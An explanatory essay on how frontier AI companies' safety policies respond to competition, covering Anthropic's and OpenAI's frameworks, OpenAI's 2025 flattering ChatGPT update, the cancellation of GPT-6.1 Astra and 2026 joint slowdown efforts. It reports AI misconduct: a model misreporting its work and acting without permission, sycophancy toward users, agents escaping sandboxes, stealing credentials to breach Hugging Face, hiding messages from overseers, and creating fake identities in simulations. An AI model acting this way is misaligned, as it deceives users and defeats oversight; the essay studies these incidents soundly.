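In early December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. An appendix to this version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the company will do in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. | To require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
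| **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could introduce something as good at a similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

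"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

The first promise resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. That promise would be of little use in late 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. If several companies reach the threshold together and one of them has weak safeguards, neither promise requires Anthropic to wait. The race models predict the most danger in this same situation.

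In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

A promise to be as careful as one's rivals can nevertheless change a race. In the earlier example of two companies with monitors, each company earned $3 billion a year if both kept their monitors, nothing if both dropped them, and $5 billion if only it dropped its monitor. Suppose the rival keeps its monitor as long as the company does, but takes a year to notice a breach. Dropping the monitor then earns the company $5 billion in the first year and nothing once the rival drops its monitor too, while keeping it earns $6 billion over two years. A company that plans at least two years ahead should keep its monitor.

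This works only if the companies can see each other's safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, concedes that the company often can't tell how careful its competitors are or how capable their unreleased models are. He describes the appendix as a signal of Anthropic's intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem.

The safeguards a policy starts from also matter when information about rivals is poor. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals were careless. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if its rivals are careful or far behind. If nobody knows what the rivals are doing, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong ones.

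### OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's condition

OpenAI had already accounted for competition in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which divides dangerous capabilities into two grades. A model has High capability in biology, for example, if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Critical capability would create a new route to severe harm, such as letting an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

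Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April of that year, the company may reduce its safeguards if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must meet four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the other developer has done this.
2. It judges that reducing its own safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
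3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to prove it.

The clause is narrower than Anthropic's October 2024 clause, which also applied when a rival was only about to pass a danger threshold. But the second condition may be easy to meet when attackers can already use the rival's model. The fourth condition ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the least careful company. If OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a model whose filters stop 60%, the fourth condition would let OpenAI lower its own rate to just above 60%. If another company then released a similar model with filters that stopped 30%, the minimum would fall again.

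OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. Outsiders should be able to tell if it does, because the third condition requires a public statement. But OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's disclosure requirement doesn't cover these ordinary decisions, so a rival's carelessness could influence one without any announcement.

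It is unclear whether the clause is still in force. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI was still using it on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity. Later that month OpenAI shelved a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its results in alignment tests. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

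In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that its use of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It recommended these safeguards for the whole industry, because they do society much less good if only one company uses them. A year later, Anthropic separated its own plans from industry-wide recommendations.

Between 2023 and 2026, rivals' behaviour came to matter more and more:

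| Policy | What rivals have to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, September 2023** | One of them brings the world close to catastrophe | Loosen its limits, after consulting governments |
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | One of them passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards and press for regulation |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025** | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards | Decide not to adopt some of its own |
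| **OpenAI, April 2025** | One of them develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | At least one is close behind, and not all are careful | Continue without the recommended safeguards |

### Was the pause ever binding?

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and so has an interest in defending the change, but he also helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, then called ARC Evals. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, to try out rules that governments could later require, and to create agreement about the danger. METR's first description of the idea included an escape clause that let a company continue if careless rivals were rushing ahead, provided it said openly that continuing was no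 longer safe.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders thought their models could reach the next thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required protection by then without a pause that might last for years. In his view, pausing alone in the current political climate would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. And because crossing a threshold would have had such serious consequences, employees were under pressure to conclude that a model hadn't crossed it.

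Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka distinguishes revising a policy as the company learns more from turning an unconditional promise into a conditional one. If Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on its rivals, it could have written that. Another critic, thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

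Anthropic's documents mostly support the critics. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement for the British government, the company said it was "unilaterally adopting" its rules and called the promise to pause perhaps their most notable feature. The first policy contained only the emergency exception, which was much narrower than METR's escape clause, and Anthropic wrote that it expected most later changes to be incremental. Even in May 2025, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

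Karnofsky's case is stronger for the period from October 2024, when the wider exception made the promise conditional. But Williams and Freund note that the exception was in a footnote, and that Anthropic didn't correct people who thought the pause was binding. Karnofsky himself wishes the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment.

The timing fits both sides' accounts. One of the old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Karnofsky can point to this as an example of the pressure on employees' judgement. Critics can reply that Anthropic relaxed the rule just as it was about to become burdensome.

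Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to see the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, partly because these cover unreleased models that the company uses internally. But they thought that if Anthropic admitted to an unacceptable risk in a report, this would attract much less attention than a pause. They pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing or funding for the goals in its Roadmap.

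### The race to the top

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes several ways this can happen. Competitors can copy safety techniques once a company has published them. Published analyses of risk help the public oversee the whole industry. Responsible companies also attract talented people. When new recruits say they chose Anthropic because of one of its practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

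In the earlier adoption formula, this would increase *v*, the benefit to a company of using a safeguard, until a rival would lose too much by going without it. Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the race.

There is good evidence that the policies spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with comparable policies by March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that two of its internal reports paralleled Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring frontier developers to publish such policies.

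It is harder to say how much of this was due to Anthropic. The British government was also asking for such policies in 2023, and Anthropic had based its own policy on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. Other companies might have adopted something similar without Anthropic's example.

The weaker parts may have spread too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced their conditions about competitors within six months of Anthropic's wider exception. The dates don't prove that they copied it, since all three companies faced the same competition. But a company whose example makes rivals more careful could also make them less careful. Williams and Freund worry that others will use version 3.0 to justify dropping their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

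The race to the top seems to have been more successful with written policies and less demanding safeguards than with promises that could hold a company back. Many companies published policies, and some added filters against biological weapons, but Anthropic itself gave up the promise most likely to put a company behind its rivals. Karnofsky has drawn a similar lesson, and now expects companies to copy what others visibly do more than what others write in their policies.

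### Hoping for governments to act

Anthropic considered competition when it wrote its 2023 policy. The policy warned of a race to the bottom and made a narrow exception for reckless rivals, and Anthropic hoped that other companies would follow its example. It also knew that one company probably couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to its later account, it hoped that by the time models became dangerous enough to need those safeguards, the world would see the danger and governments would help coordinate a response. In that case, the promise to pause would only have to last until then.

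The policy therefore depended on a hope about governments that has largely not come true. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that governments had moved slowly and that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The laws that have passed mostly require companies to publish safety policies and follow them. One critic of Karnofsky pointed out that a European code of practice goes further, since companies are supposed to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. But each company largely decides for itself what is acceptable, so the code doesn't guarantee that if one company stops, its rivals will too.

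Williams and Freund argue that if competition really prevents Anthropic from keeping its strongest promises, then by its own reasoning the company should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, they thought its efforts fell short.

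## Two release decisions at OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

Even with a written safety policy, a company has to decide whether each new model is ready for the public. OpenAI has explained two of these decisions. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it cancelled a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before the planned launch. OpenAI had strong rivals on both occasions, so competition alone can't explain why it released the update but cancelled the new model.

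### How the flattering update passed its tests

The update was the latest of several to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such updates much as it trained InstructGPT, but scores the model's answers with several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

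The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. The total depends on how much weight each signal has:

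| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 6.6 |

If two changes each move 20% of the weight to user approval, training still favours the honest answer after either change alone, but favours flattery after both. Staff who tested the changes separately would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI checked the combined update in four ways:

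- **Automated tests** of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's personality, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could stop a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the company's pre-release tests specifically measured flattery.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the testers didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem.
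- **An A/B test**, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product, gave the update to a small number of users. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers (Willison, 2025).

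The update reached all its intended users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Besides flattering users, the model had encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

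OpenAI changed its release rules in response. It had used tests for deception and made-up facts mainly to track progress, but now it promised that any of these problems, poor reliability or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for flattery, give expert testers more weight and announce even small updates.

### Reports of shorter safety testing

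Two weeks before the update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it was balancing speed and thoroughness well.

OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that month, adding the clause about rivals with weaker safeguards. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly. Fortune (2025) reported another criticism, that the new framework made it optional to consider whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

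OpenAI's explanation of the flattering update doesn't mention a deadline or a rival. A company might prefer not to mention either, so we can't conclude much from the omission about whether the same hurry was to blame. Still, more time would not necessarily have helped. OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. Before then, it had no test for flattery and no rule that gave weight to the testers' unease. A longer A/B test with the same measures might only have collected more approval.

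Competition may have contributed indirectly. A company that needs people to keep using its product has a reason to measure whether they like it, and those measurements can influence both training and release. This can happen without anyone at the company thinking about a rival. OpenAI's account shows how user approval affected the decision, but not whether competition was why approval had so much influence.

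### Why GPT-6.1 Astra fell short

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, only a few weeks later (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It had slowed the release of Astra to allow more safety testing, because the model seemed likely to reach the company's highest level of danger in cybersecurity (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

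GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for the Wall Street Journal, describes two ways in which it was worse than its predecessor:

- **Deception.** It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.
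- **Scope and authorisation.** It pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

These faults are more dangerous together. If an agent changes a file it was told to leave alone, the user can undo the damage as long as the agent reports the change, but may not notice it until something else breaks if the report is false.

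OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. Jain added that the model had improved on its predecessor in some respects (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

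This trade-off is a kind of alignment tax. An agent that asks before every step is easy to supervise but leaves its user with much of the work, and a customer in a hurry may prefer one that asks less often. OpenAI had to decide how much the agent could do without asking, as well as whether to delay the release.

### Who could stop the release

OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, but this doesn't show who made it. According to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

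That committee has had considerable formal power. In September 2024 OpenAI said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, an agreement with the attorney general of Delaware kept the committee under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit parent and confirmed that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. Public accounts of the GPT-6.1 decision don't report that the committee used this power, and the company's leaders may have cancelled the model before the committee needed to act.

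No regulator ordered OpenAI to stop, and a rival in the same position might have chosen differently. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, called the episode a reminder that technology companies still decide what is safe. Jackson (2026) makes the same criticism in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but credits OpenAI for its choice.

### What the delay cost

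The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to lose a new product. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Nobody has published an estimate of how many did or how much revenue OpenAI lost.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the next version, on 17 November, and released GPT-6.2 Astra that month. The card came out 50 days after OpenAI confirmed it had cancelled GPT-6.1, and two and a half to seven weeks after that model would have been released in October. Anthropic led Epoch AI's index for part of November. GPT-6.1 might have kept OpenAI closer, but we can't tell without its score on the index.

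Two things limited what OpenAI lost. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so the company still had a leading model to sell. It also planned to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, the underlying network it was built on, for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI had to give up a launch and do more training, but it could keep most of what was probably the most expensive part of the work. The case is therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI would do if safety required it to discard a base model or wait for a year.

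Some people suspected a publicity stunt, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Jackson doubts this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

### Why OpenAI was more cautious in 2026

The clearest difference is what OpenAI knew when it made each decision. Before it launched the flattering update in 2025, its measurements looked good, but a few testers felt uneasy. The harm from that update may have been serious, but OpenAI hadn't measured it before the launch. In 2026, alignment tests showed that the new model was worse than the old one in two specific ways.

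OpenAI had also changed its rules in May 2025, when it promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. About 17 months later, it cancelled a model partly because of deception. The cancellation fits the new rule well, though Jain's published remarks don't mention the rule. OpenAI could also have learned the same lesson from other failures during those months.

There had been many incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and others gained access to medical data held by the Australian government. Agents that exceed their instructions were now a real danger, and GPT-6.1 had become worse in this respect. The incidents are a plausible reason for OpenAI's caution, but the evidence is circumstantial. On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier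 model before continuing to train it with reinforcement learning. This suggests that OpenAI's concern went beyond one product.

OpenAI's legal exposure had also grown. By May 2026 it had published a separate framework to show how it met new requirements in California and the European Union that had not applied in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2026). There is no public evidence that releasing GPT-6.1 would have broken these rules. OpenAI's lawyers may have worried about how a court would view a failed test if the model later caused damage, but this is a guess.

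The nonprofit's power to halt releases is an even weaker explanation, because the board's committee could also delay releases in 2025. The committee may never have considered the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI didn't announce in advance because it expected the change to be so subtle. In 2026, company leaders may have expected the committee to object. There is no way to confirm either possibility without minutes or testimony.

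Weaker competition can't explain the change either. In early September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), but by October the two companies were level on Epoch AI's index. In the simplest race models, a company in that position sacrifices safety to stay ahead, but OpenAI cancelled a more capable AI model.

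The models could still describe the incentives correctly if releasing GPT-6.1 would have been bad for business. People in the 2025 trial enjoyed the flattering model, but a company that uses an AI agent to write software has good reason to object if the agent lies about its work. So some of OpenAI's caution may have protected its reputation with customers. However, Jain's remark about laziness suggests that customers also value boldness, and it is hard to say which effect was stronger.

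### When a developer is treated as one mind

Many threat models treat a company as a single decision-maker. In Cotra's takeover argument, the imaginary company Magma either notices a danger or doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team picks a level of safety. This simplification makes an argument easier to follow, and a model of rivalry between companies can't describe every meeting inside them. But it leaves out how a warning gets from the people who notice a danger to the people who can stop a launch.

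Before the flattering update, OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on AI. None of that research had become part of the release process. Some expert testers sensed a problem, but OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against favourable numbers, and it had no test that connected those impressions to the risk that some staff already knew about. A threat model that treats OpenAI as a single mind would miss this, because it would assume that the company either didn't know about the risk or didn't care.

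A safety technique may therefore need both researchers who build a test that works and managers at the same company who let a bad result delay a product. Uber's managers had a way to check their operators' behaviour but rarely used it. A researcher who wants to prevent another update that flatters users might do more good by getting an existing test into the launch rules than by making it slightly more accurate.

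A company's assessment of a model's safety also depends on which tests it uses. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised tasks. On the day that news of GPT-6.1's cancellation broke, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. The two sets of tests measured different things, so both results can be correct. A company that considers only one of them when deciding on a release can miss the danger even if it follows its own rules.

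When a model fails a test just before its launch, the people retraining it may be under pressure to remove the warning signs rather than their cause, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI abandoned its launch date for GPT-6.1, which gave its researchers time to look for a way to fix the cause. To find out whether they succeeded, outside testers would need to examine later models with tests that OpenAI hadn't used to train them.

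## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a decision about one model. In the same months, leaders of several rival companies said publicly that the whole industry should be able to slow down, and that they needed to do it together. They produced a joint statement and several essays and proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their own training, which provides a real case to compare with models of AI races.

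### From the break-in to the employees' statement

The discussion began before the summer. On 3 June OpenAI argued that democratic governments should make the rules, not private companies acting alone. The next day Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

In July OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, could hack. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own models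 were responsible.

OpenAI later revealed that its agents had been leaving each other notes on a hidden message board for months and had also broken into four other services (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The break-in did little economic damage, but it alarmed people throughout the industry because OpenAI had lost track of what its systems were doing.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government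 to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The statement didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan they wanted the option of a slowdown rather than a pause. Experts gave Nolan a familiar reason for involving the government: a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals.

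### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic carries on

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow the release of its next model, Astra, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical grade for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously slowed a release because of a model's hacking ability. OpenAI had committed in its safety policy to pausing development at that grade. Six months earlier, Anthropic had given up its own promise to pause.

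A week later Anthropic published a 186-page report in which it concluded that, with its safeguards in place, it did not need to pause its most capable models. OpenAI then announced a wider slowdown on 18 August, which Axios covered in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did:

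- It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it trained and tested smaller ones.
- It moved risky work into more strongly isolated environments. Many Astra training runs and tests had to wait until it had done this.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

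The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If OpenAI spent $100 million running models in monitored training and tests, the monitors would add about $20 million. This alignment tax continues after a pause ends, although OpenAI may find a cheaper design, as Anthropic did with its filters.

OpenAI did not say how much computing power it moved from the paused training to other models. The amount matters because a company can use idle chips to serve customers or train something else. OpenAI had plenty of demand for computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of it (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

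A second pause followed a new escape on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be searching for information got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models and abandoned the training run involved, but kept ChatGPT and its developer services running. By OpenAI's account, the pause lasted until 1 October.

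### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

By then the heads of the companies were discussing a joint slowdown. At a staff meeting reported on 11 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival developers. At about the same time, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow down.

Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a group whose members sacrifice themselves for its success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about misalignment from the weak models of the time. He argued that in 2026 an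 extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside experts access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and training and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors who work in a similar way.
2. **Coordination between companies in democracies.** They agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked.
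3. **Coordination between countries.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. It was a useful start because companies are more likely to keep an agreement if they can see whether their rivals are keeping it.

Altman and xAI founder Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call, as Крылова (2026) reported in the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. Altman also urged countries at the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman explained to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree.

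The White House supported part of the plan. Its Accord on Super Intelligence called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry, according to Amodei, who also welcomed its work on a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By mid-November, OpenAI had also introduced evaluators, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described as "somewhat embedded". The idea had therefore spread to Anthropic's closest rival within about two months, although evaluators alone don't make a company wait.

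### Two essays on 30 November

Amodei's second essay proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing the frontier. He still ruled out a complete halt, because he thought it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and sacrifice great benefits, and because he believed AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI can be built safely.

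Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

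The other change was an experimental 14-day wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research on making later models more capable. If each new generation took 91 days to build and couldn't begin without help from the last one, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 105 days, or by about 15%. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. Amodei called the wait a small first step.

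OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

To measure progress, they suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before going below a set score. Developers can calculate perplexity for any language model, which makes it convenient, but they would all have to use the same text and count words in the same way. Perplexity also doesn't directly measure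 whether a model can hack or deceive people.

OpenAI wanted shared rules so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's essay doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Which companies gave something up

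Signing a statement costs a company almost nothing, while a delay can cost it customers. Only a few of the actions in 2026 involved a delay:

| Company and period | What it delayed | What prompted the delay | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, summer** | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and its largest run for longer | The break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs and work on products |
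| **OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October** | Training and testing of its newest models | Another agent's escape | ChatGPT and services for developers |
| **Anthropic, November to January** | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | Sales of its existing models |
| **Anthropic, announced in November** | Use of each new frontier model in capability research, for 14 days | Concern about AI that improves itself | Other uses of the model |

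Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after Claude models escaped from test environments, 北京商报 reported in September. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader discussing Amodei's second essay noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. These transfers could be separate or could partly overlap. Either would slow other work, since engineers improving security can't build products at the same time.

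Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't appear to have announced comparable delays. Google released two new models, Hydrogen and Neon, in November. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the July statement, but this didn't commit either company to anything. The attempt to slow down together has therefore produced delays at two companies, at different times and for different reasons.

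### Antitrust law, investors, Washington and China

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The main difficulty is antitrust law, which generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release no new models until March, customers would be left with older ones, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel even if the motive was safety. Either company could legally wait alone, but then it would bear the whole commercial cost. A government rule could remove both problems by requiring every developer to wait.

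Investors add to the pressure. In August OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that the length of their safety efforts would depend partly on the market and partly on how hard it was to verify alignment. Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, so a stock market listing doesn't rule out restraint. A longer delay while a rival was taking Anthropic's customers would test that restraint more.

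Competition for staff can instead push companies to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, and Freedman thought more researchers would have left if it hadn't paused. A company that needs these researchers to build its next model has a commercial reason to listen to them.

The US government was also holding back models, but without a clear common rule. According to Nolan, Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that can't predict when officials will intervene can't easily plan around its rivals' delays. But a company gives up less by delaying voluntarily if the government might have imposed a delay anyway.

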